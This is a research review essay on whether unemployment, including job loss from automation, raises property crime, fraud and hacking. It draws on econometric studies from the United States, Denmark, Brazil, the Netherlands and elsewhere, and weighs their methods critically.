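In *Does Unemployment Increase Crime?*, Lin (2007) used changes in the exchange rate to estimate how unemployment affected crime in American states between 1974 and 2000. A strong dollar makes imports cheap and American exports expensive, which hurts states with a lot of manufacturing the most. The dollar rose by about a third between 1980 and 1985, which Lin estimated was enough to add 3.6 percentage points to unemployment in an average state. In a simple comparison of states, property crime rose 1.8% for each extra percentage point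 of unemployment. When Lin used only the changes in unemployment linked to the exchange rate, the rise was about 4% to 6%. Lin found no clear effect on violent crime.

The instrumented figure may be two or three times larger because of errors in the unemployment figures, the fall in drinking and spending, or the instrument's focus on factory workers, who may respond more strongly than other people. These explanations are more likely than Lin's suggestion that the simple comparison is too low partly because crime itself creates unemployment. If crime raises unemployment, a simple comparison should exaggerate the effect of unemployment on crime. Lin also replaced the overall unemployment rate with the rates for teenagers, men, manufacturing workers and African Americans, and found nothing significant. That result is awkward, because an effect of unemployment on theft should be easiest to see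 in groups such as young men and factory workers.

Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002), in *Crime Rates and Local Labor Market Opportunities in the United States*, studied wages as well as unemployment, focusing on men without a college education. Their main sample covers 705 counties from 1979 to 1997. They used a shift-share instrument to check that the results did not simply reflect employers and workers moving away from crime. Lin reports that their instrumented estimate for unemployment was only about 2%.

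| Study | Places and period | Outside cause of unemployment | Rise in property crime per extra point of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael and Winter-Ebmer | US states, 1971–1996 | Military contracts and oil shocks | 2.8% to 5.0% |
| Lin | US states, 1974–2000 | Dollar exchange rate | 4% to 6% |
| Gould and colleagues | US counties, 1979–1997 | National trends in local industries | About 2% |

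Wages mattered more than unemployment in the long run. Between 1979 and 1993, the average wage of men without a college education fell by about 23%. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues estimated this fall to account for 43% of the rise in property crime over the period and 53% of the rise in violent crime, compared with 24% and 8% for higher unemployment. Gould and colleagues argue that unemployment often ends quickly, whereas a lasting fall in wages lowers what an unskilled man can expect to earn from legal work for the rest of his life. This fits Ehrlich's model, in which a pay cut can raise crime even among people who keep their jobs.

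Unemployment is linked to theft outside the United States too. Hjalmarsson and colleagues cite studies of Swedish municipalities and French departments in the 1990s that found more property crime where unemployment rose, even though people out of work received more generous support than in the United States.

### Why crime fell in some recessions

Between 1991 and 2000, American unemployment fell by about two percentage points and property crime fell by 29%. On Lin's figures, the improvement in the job market alone would have cut property crime by 8% to 12%, or roughly a third of the total decline. The economist Steven Levitt, in a well-known 2004 article on why crime fell, agreed that unemployment affects theft but gave the economy only a minor role. He used simpler estimates, in which property crime falls by about 1% for each percentage-point drop in unemployment, implying a reduction of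 only 2% over the period.

Property crime fell significantly during the recession that began at the end of 2007, even though unemployment doubled from about 5% to nearly 10%, according to City Journal's *Crime and the Great Recession*. FBI figures show that robberies fell by 8% and car thefts by 17% from 2008 to 2009. In New York City, burglary fell by 10% between 2008 and 2010.

These national figures are consistent with the state comparisons. The state studies remove nationwide changes in each year, then test whether crime did worse where unemployment rose more. Crime may fall everywhere but fall less in the places that lose the most jobs. Something similar seems to have happened in Germany, where Lastauskas and Tatsi compared 402 regions in 2009 and 2010. Regions where the crisis pushed up unemployment had more burglary and more theft of and from vehicles as a result. The researchers'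 model allows crime in one region to spill over into its neighbours.

The American experience, however, casts doubt on the largest estimates. If each extra point of unemployment raised property crime by 4% to 6%, five points should have raised it by at least a fifth. Property crime fell instead, so something else would have had to push it down by more than a fifth within two or three years. By comparison, the whole decline of the 1990s was 29% and took nine years. If each point raised property crime by only 1% to 2%, the other force would have had to offset a rise of just 5% to 10%, which is much easier to believe.

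Part of what offsets the effect of unemployment on crime may be the drop in drinking and spending during a recession, which Raphael and Winter-Ebmer describe. An estimate that excludes this drop isolates the effect of unemployment, so it overstates how much crime would rise in a town during an ordinary slump. Job losses from a new technology might be different, because people who kept their jobs could go on buying things worth stealing.

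When the pandemic hit in 2020, American unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April. Over the year, according to the FBI, property crime fell by about 8% and murders rose by almost 30%, the reverse of what studies of unemployment would predict. But lockdowns kept residents at home, where they deterred burglars, and left fewer shops open to steal from. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of job loss, but 2020 does show that mass unemployment need not bring a wave of theft if people keep their incomes and thieves have fewer opportunities.

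### Competition from imports

From the 1990s, cheap Chinese goods put many American factories out of business. Counties that made furniture or toys were more exposed than those that did not. Economists can measure each county's exposure by combining the growth in China's exports in each industry (the shift) with the county's earlier mix of industries (the share). The most exposed areas lost jobs and wages for years, so they are a better guide to lasting displacement than a short recession is.

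*Mass Layoffs and the Dynamics of Local Crime Rates* (Rollins, 2024) reviews three studies that used this method. Feler and Senses found more property crime in areas that faced more import competition, but no increase in violence. Che and co-authors found increases in both, and considered stress, alcohol and inequality as explanations but could not single one out. Beach and Lopresti also found increases in both, except in the states with the most generous unemployment benefits.

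Feler and Senses also found that tax revenue fell in the affected places and that local governments cut spending on public services, but not on public safety. This makes it less likely that police cuts, rather than lost jobs, caused the extra crime, although the same budget has to cover more investigations when crime rises.

The effects were more violent in Brazil and Mexico. Brazil cut tariffs sharply in the 1990s, and Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea compared regions whose industries had been heavily protected with regions whose industries had little protection. Homicide rose temporarily, relative to the national average, in the regions that faced the most new foreign competition. They studied homicide because it was the only crime measured consistently across Brazil's regions over the period. Lost employment seems to have mattered more than lower earnings, poorer public services or greater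 inequality. In Mexico, Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima found that drug-related killings increased in municipalities where competition from China raised unemployment.

Factory job losses led to killings in Mexico but mostly to theft in the United States. One plausible reason is that people without legal work take whatever illegal work is available nearby. Where violent drug gangs are recruiting, more unemployed men means more recruits. Elsewhere, the easiest way to get money illegally is to steal from a shop or a parked car. If this explanation is right, the local criminal market determines which crimes rise, and the same would be true of hacking.

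### When a county loses 1% of its jobs

Rollins's own study, an unfinished draft from April 2024 covering 1990 to 2010, comes closest to linking the evidence on individuals to the evidence on areas, because it starts from actual layoffs. American workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade could apply for federal help, and the applications record how many people each firm dismissed, where and when. Rollins used these records to identify 590 counties where manufacturers in one broad sector laid off at least 1% of the labour force in a single year, and compared them with 1,254 counties without such a layoff.

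In the year of the layoff and the five years after it, property crime averaged 6.1% higher than it would otherwise have been, and violent crime 6.0% higher. That is about 14 more property crimes and 4 more violent crimes a year for every 10,000 residents. Burglary and theft clearly rose. Robbery and car theft seem to have risen too, though this is less certain. Murder showed no detectable change. The effects were smallest in the first year and grew over the next five.

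The individual studies show the opposite pattern. In Norway the extra offending by displaced men faded within about four years, and in Brazil it rose quickly and then levelled off. These studies follow a fixed group of people, many of whom find work again. A county's crime rate can keep rising while those people recover if the layoffs also harm others, as they did in Rollins's data. Manufacturing employment fell immediately, but restaurants, hotels, finance and estate agencies lost jobs more slowly, until employment there averaged more than 2% lower. Average wages in construction, education and health fell by a little over 1%, though the original layoffs were not in any of these industries.

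The official unemployment rate misses much of this. It returned to normal within about three years, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. Unemployment benefit payments rose by about 7% in the year of the layoff and the year after, then fell back. Some people were therefore still without work when their benefits ran out. Total wages per resident were still falling five years after the layoff.

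Affected counties employed about as many police officers as before, so police numbers do not explain the growth in crime. Each officer had about 3.5% more offences to deal with, but the share of crimes that the police solved did not fall significantly.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Rollins counts a county as affected from its first large layoff onwards, so later layoffs in the same county could add to the rising trend and make the effect of a single shock seem to grow over time. He also chose the 1% threshold after trying several, because the effect on crime became consistently significant from that point, and choosing a threshold this way tends to make the result look stronger than it is.

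The effect is also surprisingly large. A typical layoff in the study put about 1.8% of the labour force out of work, or roughly 80 people for every 10,000 residents. Eighteen extra crimes a year therefore means more than one for every five people laid off. In Norway and Denmark, only four or five extra men per 1,000 who lost their jobs got into trouble with the law in the first year. Some gap is expected, since the police never solve most thefts, one thief may commit dozens, and the applications miss many layoffs. But the difference is about fortyfold, so either the harm to neighbours, relatives and other workers is very large or something else was also raising crime in these counties.

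Rollins also compared layoffs by how well the industry paid. After layoffs in the lower-paying half, property crime rose by 9.1% and violent crime by 15.6%. After layoffs in the better-paying half, property crime rose by 4.4% and violent crime did not change. The better-paying half contains few professionals. Its cutoff was about $5,200 a year below the county's average wage, so it includes manufacturers that paid less than the typical local employer. The comparison suggests that crime rises less when laid-off workers have more money to fall back on, which agrees with the Brazilian findings on savings, but it does not show how layoffs of software engineers would affect crime.

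### Robots

Industrial robots are the nearest precedent for job loss through automation. Liang, Sabia and Dave (2025), in *Robots and Crime*, give the first estimates of their effect on crime in the United States. They measured how exposed each county was to robots with a shift-share formula:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the county's jobs in 1975 × European robots in that industry per 1,000 workers)

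Liang and colleagues used data on robots in nine European countries because American firms might buy robots in response to local conditions, such as a shortage of workers, that also affect crime. European purchases show which industries the technology suited, regardless of where the factories were. A county that built cars in 1975 therefore has high exposure whether or not its own plants bought any robots. For 2004 to 2010, when American figures were also available, they used the European measure to isolate the effect of robots actually installed in America.

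A 10% increase in exposure to robots raised arrests for property crime by 0.2% to 0.3%. This is equivalent to a rise of about 5% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, which was a large increase at the time. Arrests for burglary and for ordinary theft each rose by a little under 4%, and those for vehicle theft by 15%. Arrests for violent crime did not change noticeably. Property crime arrests rose among women as well as men, which adds to the evidence from layoff studies that cover only men. The increase came from people under 55.

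Several checks support the finding. Before robots spread, arrest trends were similar in counties that were later exposed to them and counties that were not. Robot adoption in the 2000s had no apparent link to arrests in the 1970s and 1980s, which it could not have affected. Liang and colleagues also shuffled the robot figures among industries at random a thousand times, and the shuffled data did not reproduce the result.

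Robots reduced employment in exposed counties up to 2010, but not between 2011 and 2016, and Liang and colleagues found little sign of extra arrests in the later period. The effect on crime therefore appears to have come from job loss, and automation that leaves employment intact may have no effect on crime.

Liang and colleagues calculate that robots led to one additional property arrest for about every 60 workers who lost employment. But the separate effects they report for 1993 to 2010, 0.059 more arrests and about 11 fewer people in work per 1,000 adults, imply about one arrest for every 190 workers. That lower rate would be close to the individual results from Norway and Denmark. Even the rate of one in 60 is far below what Rollins's estimates would suggest, after allowing for the many thefts that end without an arrest.

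The two American studies also differ on timing. The effect of robots on crime was strongest in the first year and had shrunk by about two-thirds after four years or more, whereas crime kept rising in the counties Rollins studied. The evidence that a local shock draws more and more people into crime over time therefore comes mainly from one unfinished paper.

Liang and colleagues estimate that the extra crime cost $322 million from 2004 to 2010, or about $50 million a year. The figure comes from multiplying some 47,000 additional arrests by $6,815 per offence. The true cost was probably several times higher, because there are many more thefts than arrests. It would still be a tiny fraction of the yearly cost of all crime in the United States, which one estimate puts at $4.7 trillion to $5.8 trillion.

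The study by Liang and colleagues shows that automation can raise theft when it takes away factory jobs, but it provides almost no information about automation of professional work, which limits its use in predicting the effects of AI. The robots of the period welded, painted and packed. Liang and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that robots reduced employment for most education groups but not for people with a master's degree or more.

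Research on China does not yet show whether robots raise or lower crime, because two studies reached opposite conclusions. Fang and Miao (2025) found less crime where firms installed more robots, and attributed this largely to better job opportunities for people with little education. Zhang and Zhang (2023), using similar data for the same years, found more violent crime, property crime and fraud. Liang and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. Giuntella and co-authors found that robots reduced employment and wages in China, especially among the less educated. This counts against Fang and Miao's explanation but does not show that their crime figures are wrong.

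### Starting work in a recession

Layoff studies leave out people who never get a first job. Bell, Bindler and Machin set out to study these people by comparing those who left school in years of high unemployment with those who left in better years. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, because year of birth doesn't depend on the job market sixteen or eighteen years later.

Young men in the United States who entered the labour market when unemployment was five percentage points above normal were 5.5% more likely to go to prison at some point in the next two decades, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute that published the research as a discussion paper. The effect in Britain was of similar size. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that people who enter the labour market during a recession are 10% more likely to be arrested in the United States and 4% more likely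 in Britain.

These results differ from the others in how long the effect lasts. Groups that left school during a recession still had more arrests ten years later, long after the recession had ended, particularly for property crime. In Britain the difference in property crime disappeared after 15 to 20 years, but the difference in violent crime grew. Bell and his co-authors argue that leaving school in a recession can start a criminal career that continues after jobs return.

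If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, the harm might therefore outlast the disruption by a decade or more. However, the effect found in the United States comes mainly from young men who dropped out of high school. Graduates who cannot find a first programming job have better alternatives and are much less likely to offend to begin with, so these results give little reason to expect the same response from them.

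## Whether hard times increase fraud and other white-collar crime

The layoff studies contain almost no separate evidence on fraud. The 43% rise in crimes for money among laid-off Brazilians combines fraud with other offences. The Danish study reports fraud and forgery separately from other crimes, but it found so few extra offenders that the two would account for only one or two of them. The area-level studies mostly count theft and violence.

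The remaining evidence is less direct. It consists mainly of Danish conviction records from the years around the 2008 financial crisis and of American research on financial advisers and executives who hadn't lost their jobs.

### Fraud that needs a job and fraud that does not

A layoff gives people a motive for fraud, but it also removes the opportunity for frauds that require a particular job. These include embezzlement, insider trading by an executive who buys shares before the public hears about a merger, and "churning", in which a financial adviser trades far too often in a client's account to collect commissions. People who have been laid off can still lie on a tax return, use a stolen card number or take payment online for goods that do not exist.

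Losing a job can even create opportunities for fraud. People must become unemployed before they can claim unemployment benefit while secretly working. Danish employers report wages directly to the tax authorities, so employees can hide little of their pay, but a laid-off programmer who goes freelance has far more control over what the authorities see.

Most fraud convictions in Denmark are for offences that people can commit without a job. In *Do Financial Misconduct Experiences Spur White-Collar Crime?*, Andersen, Hanspal and Meisner Nielsen (2019) linked police records to tax, employment and education registers for about three million people aged 20 to 60. Of the 27,664 fraud convictions they counted between 2003 and 2012, only 5% were for embezzlement. Nearly half were in a general category that includes credit-card and benefit fraud, about a fifth were for forgery and a tenth were for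 tax offences. Convictions probably understate how common embezzlement is, since some employers quietly dismiss thieves instead of calling the police.

Unemployed people had about twice the odds of a fraud conviction in 2005, after allowing for age, sex, education, income, wealth and earlier white-collar convictions. They were no more likely than other people to commit corporate offences, such as breaking the rules on accounting, pollution or working hours. We would expect this pattern if people without jobs lack access to some crimes but not others. But the comparison looks at people at one point in time and doesn't follow them through a layoff. Part of the link with fraud may also arise because most people caught cheating on unemployment benefit will be on record as unemployed.

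Danish courts convicted about 0.7 in every 1,000 adults of a fraud committed in 2005. Even if unemployment does double that rate, it would add less than one convicted fraudster a year for every 1,000 people who lost their jobs.

### Who the white-collar offenders are

White-collar crime is defined by how the offence works, not by who commits it, although the term suggests accountants and lawyers. Danish white-collar offenders in 2005 were better off than other criminals but worse off than the public.

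| People aged 20–60 in 2005 | No conviction | White-collar conviction | Other conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 12.1 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Yearly income (kroner) | 308,000 | 251,000 | 188,000 |
| Net wealth (kroner) | 240,000 | 32,000 | −2,000 |
| Own their home or other property | 23% | 17% | 6% |
| Married | 52% | 37% | 21% |
| Self-employed | 2.0% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Work in finance | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
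| Share of the year unemployed | 4.9% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Earlier conviction of any kind | 11% | 53% | 71% |

White-collar offenders had been unemployed for about as much of the year as burglars and other offenders. More than half already had a criminal record, and few worked in finance. The self-employed stand out, and nearly half of their convictions were for offences only an employer can commit, such as failing to insure staff properly or breaking the rules on working hours and pay.

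So when white-collar convictions rise in Denmark, most of the additional people convicted are probably not professionals. But educated fraudsters may be better at avoiding conviction, as Ehrlich argued, and conviction records can't show how many did.

### Why Danish convictions rose after 2007

Danish courts convicted 3,409 people of white-collar crimes committed in 2007 and 4,825 of such crimes committed in 2012, an increase of more than 40%. The number convicted of fraud rose by 55%, from 1,662 to 2,569, and the number convicted of corporate offences rose by almost as much. Unemployment jumped from 2.5% in 2008 to over 6% in 2010.

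The recession may not explain the increase, although many newspapers blamed it at the time. Fraud had been falling for years before the crisis, and the 2012 figure was only slightly above the 2,494 of 2003, when the economy was much stronger. Most of the increase also came late, with fraud rising by only 5% between 2008 and 2009 and by 20% between 2011 and 2012.

Andersen and colleagues tested whether economic conditions could account for the rise. First they used records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how strongly each of about twenty characteristics, such as a person's wealth or the local rate of policing, went with white-collar convictions. Then they measured how far the average of each characteristic had moved between 2005 and 2012, and calculated

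predicted extra offenders = offenders per 1,000 people for each unit of the characteristic × change in its average × number of people in thousands

Each additional percent of the year that people spent unemployed was associated with 0.026 more offenders per 1,000 people. Average time unemployed fell by 1.7 percentage points between 2005 and 2012, and the sample contained about 2.98 million people. Multiplying these figures gives a decrease of just over 130 offenders.

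| What changed between 2005 and 2012 | Predicted change in white-collar offenders |
|---|---|
| Police brought charges in a larger share of reported crimes | +331 |
| People had less wealth | +145 |
| Local wages grew more slowly | +82 |
| People spent less of the year unemployed | −133 |
| Everything else | −33 |
| Total | +392 |

The actual increase between those two years was 904. The paper's text gives the predicted increase as 347 rather than 392, but either figure is only about 40% of the actual rise. Andersen and colleagues conclude that ordinary economic motives do not adequately explain it.

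This doesn't show that job loss is irrelevant. By the study's measure, Danes spent less time unemployed in 2012 than in 2005, so comparing those years can't test the effect of rising unemployment. Comparing 2008 with 2010 would have been better, because unemployment rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The same formula associates a rise of that size with roughly 270 more white-collar offenders, and the actual increase was 584. This estimate is crude, because the official unemployment rate differs slightly from the study's measure and the association may not be causal, but it is consistent with unemployment having contributed to the increase.

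Policing is the largest item in the prediction and the hardest to interpret. Andersen and colleagues expected more policing to deter crime, but in their data it went with more convictions, presumably because the police caught more existing offenders. Their measure covers policing in general. If the authorities also began looking harder for benefit or tax cheats after the crisis, convictions would have risen without any change in behavior, and the model would not have accounted for it. The formula also doesn't allow for the possibility that a given loss of income or work pushes people harder toward crime when everyone around them is short of money too.

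### Customers of failed banks

Andersen and colleagues suspected that the missing factor was being cheated. Eight publicly traded Danish banks failed between 2008 and 2012. Many of their customers had bought shares in their own bank because its staff encouraged them to, sometimes with money the bank lent them for the purpose. Shareholders lost an average of about 36,000 kroner, or 15% of their portfolios. The authorities charged executives at five of the banks with misconduct and decided that managers at the other three were not liable.

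The researchers could therefore compare fraud convictions before and after the crisis in two groups of customers who had lost money in much the same way, only one of which had banked with alleged wrongdoers. They left out people who worked in finance or already had a white-collar conviction. Customers of the prosecuted banks became two to three times as likely to be convicted of fraud, depending on the comparison. The result held when the researchers excluded everyone with any criminal record, so the increase came mainly from first-time offenders. Theft and violence did not rise in the same way. The effect on fraud was about 75 extra convictions per 100,000 people, measured against everyone who held shares in their own bank.

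Andersen and colleagues argue that need cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because both had lost savings. News of the scandals reached the whole country, so it is unlikely that only one group learned how fraud works. They infer that the customers' moral objections had weakened. Newspapers were reporting that executives who had ruined their banks were leaving with generous pensions, and some customers may have felt that the rules no longer applied to them either. A 2020 version of *Do Financial Misconduct Experiences Spur White-Collar Crime?* repeats the main result and again gives a non-financial explanation.

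The design is clever, but it compares five banks with three, and any other difference between those banks or the people they attracted could explain the result. The main comparison also counts all of 2008 to 2012 as "after", even though Amagerbanken, which had more than half of the prosecuted banks' shareholders, did not fail until February 2011. A second version avoids this problem by counting the years from each bank's own failure. It still shows an increase, but it uses the broader comparison group of people with shares in any bank. The 2018 draft reporting these results is unfinished, and one of its tables of checks is blank.

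It is also unclear what the customers were reacting to. Several of the cases ended in little or no punishment. Prosecutors dropped one because of a procedural error, and a former director of Tønder Bank paid a fine of only 5,000 kroner. But some verdicts, including the final acquittal of Amagerbanken's board in 2017, came years after the crimes in the data, so the customers could not have known at the time that those bankers would escape punishment.

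Research from Finland suggests that imprisoning people for financial crimes reduces crime among their colleagues. In *Punishing Financial Crimes*, Huttunen, Kaila and coauthors used the random assignment of judges in Finnish courts, where some judges are more likely than others to impose prison sentences. When a defendant in a financial case went to prison, the likelihood that the defendant's colleagues committed crimes fell by 27 percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that people are influenced by whether wrongdoers are punished fairly, but equally consistent with a simple fear of prison, which doesn't depend on fairness.

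A layoff might have a similar effect. A worker whose employer replaces her with software while announcing record profits might well feel cheated. But a layoff is usually legal, and everyone involved knows it, whereas the Danish customers had taken advice from people they trusted, lost their savings and then seen the authorities accuse those people of crimes. Testing whether resentment over layoffs leads to fraud would require comparing workers whose bosses took large bonuses during the cuts with workers whose bosses took pay cuts too. None of the layoff studies does this, so the link is a conjecture. If it is right, crime could depend on how companies carry out layoffs as well as on how many people they dismiss.

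### Money trouble among people who still have jobs

The best evidence that financial pressure makes professionals cheat comes from American financial advisers. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen, 2021) used advisers' home addresses to track the value of their houses, then compared each adviser's conduct over time with that of colleagues at the same firm who lived in the same ZIP code. Advisers whose homes did worse in value committed more misconduct. Differences between employers or local economies can't explain this result, because the colleagues being compared shared both.

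Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers' housing losses predicted misconduct even against customers in other states, whose own homes were in different markets. They looked at these customers because when house prices fall in a town, an adviser's local customers lose money too, and may complain about things they would once have let pass. Some of the misconduct was clearly deliberate, such as the churning mentioned in an earlier version of the work, *Essays on Financial Incentives* (Van Alfen, 2019).

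The effect was stronger among advisers who had trouble borrowing, which fits the economic theory closely. The response to layoffs in Brazil was similarly strongest among workers who probably had little to fall back on. The effect was also stronger among advisers whose careers would suffer less if they were caught, as Becker's model predicts. Education and a professional license evidently do not stop people from responding to money trouble with misconduct. But not all misconduct is a crime, and these advisers had lost housing wealth while keeping their jobs, so they still had clients they could cheat.

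Research on company executives seems to contradict this. In *Do They Do It for the Money?*, Bhattacharya and Marshall (2011) studied top managers indicted for insider trading in the United States between 1989 and 2002. They expected money to be the main reason for such crimes, although a prosecutor in the Enron case had told them that executives commit them because they think they can get away with it. If money was the main reason, Becker's model implies that the poorer executives should have offended more.

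Bhattacharya and Marshall found instead that executives indicted for insider trading tended to be richer than their peers, even after allowing for age, industry and the size and growth prospects of the firm. One possible reason is that richer executives come across more lucrative secrets. To check this, Bhattacharya and Marshall looked at trades made before mergers, where the rise in the share price over the 30 days before the announcement shows roughly how much an insider could gain. The richer executives still offended more. Another possibility is that regulators prefer to make an example of the rich, but a statistical correction for this did not change the result. Don Tyson, one of the world's richest people at the time, made only $46,125 from his illegal trades.

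Bhattacharya and Marshall compared richer executives with poorer ones, but even the poorer ones ran public companies, and none was close to the point where a missed paycheck might make crime attractive. Dimmock and colleagues followed the same people as their wealth changed, which is much closer to what happens in a layoff. The executive study shows that white-collar crime often has nothing to do with hardship, but it does not rule out that hardship leads some people to commit it.

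Fraud that people commit through their jobs may even be more common in good times. McLean, Wang and Zhao found that financial advisers in places where people were especially optimistic about local stocks were 23% more likely to be involved in a misconduct case the following year than advisers in less optimistic places. Trusting customers are easier to cheat, so in an ordinary recession professionals may have more reason to commit fraud but fewer easy victims. Job losses from automation could be different if they came while share prices were rising, because investors would still be confident and some of their advisers would be worried about money.

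The risk of fraud that requires a job may therefore be highest before a layoff. An accountant who expects her employer to replace her next year still has access to the accounts, and a pay cut may already have left her short of money. She loses most of that access when she leaves, although some former employees hack back in. The Norwegian records show more criminal charges in the year before a layoff, but the published categories do not indicate whether any of them were for fraud.

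## Whether employment keeps people out of hacking

An outsider can break into a company's network from home, so a laid-off programmer loses less criminal opportunity than a laid-off bookkeeper. No published study appears to have followed hackers through a mass layoff. The closest evidence, from Dutch police records, shows no clear sign that people who hacked did so more often in years when they had no job, but the records contain too few hackers to rule out a sizeable effect.

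### Comparing hackers with themselves

*Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) covered every adult resident of the Netherlands whom the police suspected of a crime between 2000 and 2012, except in 2010. Of these, 870 were suspected of a cyber-dependent crime, most often breaking into a computer or account, and 1,144,740 were suspected of a traditional crime, which here includes online fraud. More than half of the cyber-dependent crime suspects, 470 people, were also suspected of a traditional crime.

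The researchers had no mass layoffs to study, so they dealt with differences between people by using a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with the same person in other years. In simplified form,

log odds of being a suspect in a given year = a constant for the person + a constant for the year + β × (1 if the person has a job, 0 if not) + similar terms for study and family

The person's constant accounts for everything about them that stays the same over the period, such as curiosity or patience. The year's constant accounts for changes that affect everyone, as in the layoff studies. β is the remaining difference associated with having a job.

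Suppose 100 men each have a job in six years out of ten, and the police suspect each man of hacking in exactly one of the ten. If jobs make no difference, about 60 of the 100 suspected offences should fall in years when the man had a job. A count well below 60 would suggest that jobs prevent hacking, and a count well above 60 would suggest that jobs encourage it.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. A ratio of 0.90 means the odds of being a suspect were 10% lower in years with a job, which would lower the count in the example from 60 to about 57. A ratio of 1.14 would raise it from 60 to about 63. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

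| Circumstance | Odds ratio for hacking | Range for hacking | Odds ratio for traditional crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job outside the IT sector | 0.90 | 0.72–1.12 | 0.93 |
| Job in the IT sector | 1.14 | 0.70–1.84 | 0.89 |
| Studying another subject | 1.10 | 0.72–1.69 | 0.92 |
| Studying IT | 1.06 | 0.50–2.26 | 0.88 |
| Living with a partner | 0.69 | 0.50–0.94 | 0.79 |
| Living with a partner and child | 0.54 | 0.39–0.75 | 0.81 |
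| Living with a child but no partner | 1.81 | 1.02–3.21 | 1.07 |

(The table compares jobs with having no job, study with not studying, and households with living alone.)

Jobs and study of every kind were associated with less traditional crime, and those estimates are precise because the data cover over a million suspects. For hacking, none of the four work and study estimates is statistically significant. Only the estimates for IT jobs and study run in opposite directions for hacking and traditional crime, although the paper's abstract describes the effects as opposite in general. The estimate for jobs outside IT is almost the same for both kinds of crime.

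Family life had a clearer relationship with hacking. Living with a partner and child was associated with a much larger drop in hacking than in traditional crime. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues had expected it to make little difference to hacking, because relatives can't easily tell what someone is doing on a computer. People with families may have more to lose, or less time alone at the computer. A partner's income might also help. In Denmark, the rise in property crime after layoffs was largest among men who were the only adult at home, and the Dutch lone parents had higher odds of hacking than people living alone. But the Dutch study did not measure household income, so it can't test this explanation.

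### How large an effect the data could hide

The estimate for IT jobs was not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. It would have reached significance only if having an IT job raised the odds of hacking by at least about 60% or cut them by at least almost 40%. Inverted to describe losing an IT job, the range in the table runs from a 46% decrease in the odds of hacking to a 42% increase. The increases in overall crime after layoffs in Norway, Brazil and Denmark, about 20% to 39%, all fall within that range.

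Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues think that even their non-significant estimates matter, because the data include every Dutch suspect rather than a sample. That is reasonable for describing those 870 people, but anyone using the results to predict what other hackers would do has to allow for luck, which affected who hacked in which year and whom the police caught. The researchers also tested whether IT jobs affected hacking differently from traditional crime, and found no significant difference.

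The study's design probably understates how much a job protects against crime of any kind. Being without a job outside IT raised the odds of traditional crime by only about 8%, well below the increases in the layoff studies. One reason is that many people without a job are ill, retired or at home by choice. Another is that the study uses each person's job status on 1 January, so someone who loses a job in February and hacks a company in November counts as employed.

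As in the Norwegian data, the crime may also have caused some of the job losses. If the police arrest an employed hacker in March and his employer dismisses him in April, his record shows an offence in a year with a job, followed by years with neither a job nor an offence. This looks as though the job led to the crime. The bias could be especially strong in IT, where employers have good reason to dismiss a hacker.

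The police also catch very few hackers. In a national survey, 4.9% of the Dutch population reported being victims of hacking in 2016, while the study's 870 suspects average only about 70 a year. The gap between offending and detection is also large for youth crime in general. The Dutch justice ministry's research centre (WODC) found in *self reported offending* that the share of juveniles who admitted a crime in 2023 was more than ten times the share registered as offenders by the authorities.

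The hackers police catch may not be the skilled ones. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues point out that Dutch police records do not distinguish an advanced intrusion from guessing the password to someone's email. They also cite the view that the most capable offenders attack from abroad. Their findings may therefore apply more to amateurs than to displaced security engineers. The data also end in 2012, before ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, grew into a large criminal business. An unemployed programmer now has more ways to make money from an intrusion than the people in the study had.

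### Whether IT jobs supply the opportunity

Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that ordinary jobs keep people away from crime, while IT jobs and courses also give them the knowledge, access and contacts to hack. They cite Dutch case studies of organised cybercrime in which criminal groups sometimes approached IT workers and students directly.

They reason that IT workers do not seem to be under looser supervision or to have less to lose than other workers, because IT jobs reduced traditional crime significantly more than other jobs did. If IT jobs still fail to reduce hacking, something must be offsetting their protective effect, and the obvious candidate is the opportunity to hack that these jobs provide.

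The argument is sensible, but it depends on an estimate of 1.14 that could easily be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that hackers are easier to catch while they have a job, because a company that discovers an intrusion by its own staff has access logs and a short list of suspects. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues see no reason to think that detection depends on employment, but they don't report whether the suspects had attacked their own employers, which would help to test this explanation. They also define IT work by the employer's industry, so a programmer at a bank counts as working outside IT and a receptionist at a software company counts as working in it, which makes the comparison less clear.

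*Distinct group, distinct traits?* (Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2025), a later survey of 1,240 Dutch people aged 16 to 25, found a much stronger link with IT work. Of those who admitted ever committing a cyber-dependent offence, 23.9% had worked in IT, compared with 4% of those who admitted no offence. But there were only 46 such offenders after weighting the sample to match the Dutch population, so the 23.9% is about eleven people. Most of the 46 had defaced a website, and only nine reported technical hacking.

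The survey also doesn't show whether the job came before the offence. Teenagers who enjoy breaking into computers may well choose to work with them later. The fixed-effects model removes lasting differences like this between people, and in the Dutch register the link with IT jobs was weak. The two studies cover different people and years, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the gap in the survey reflects who goes into IT rather than the effect of the job. There is even less evidence that IT courses cause hacking. After allowing for IT jobs and other factors, Bekkers and colleagues found no significant link between studying IT and hacking, and their estimate pointed towards less hacking among IT students.

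### Age, motives and money

Dutch research partly supports hacking's reputation as a teenage crime. According to Red Hot Cyber, an analysis for the Dutch House of Representatives found that offending among young offenders peaks between the ages of 17 and 20, and that interest in hacking often fades by 20. Most people in that group do not yet have a career they could lose.

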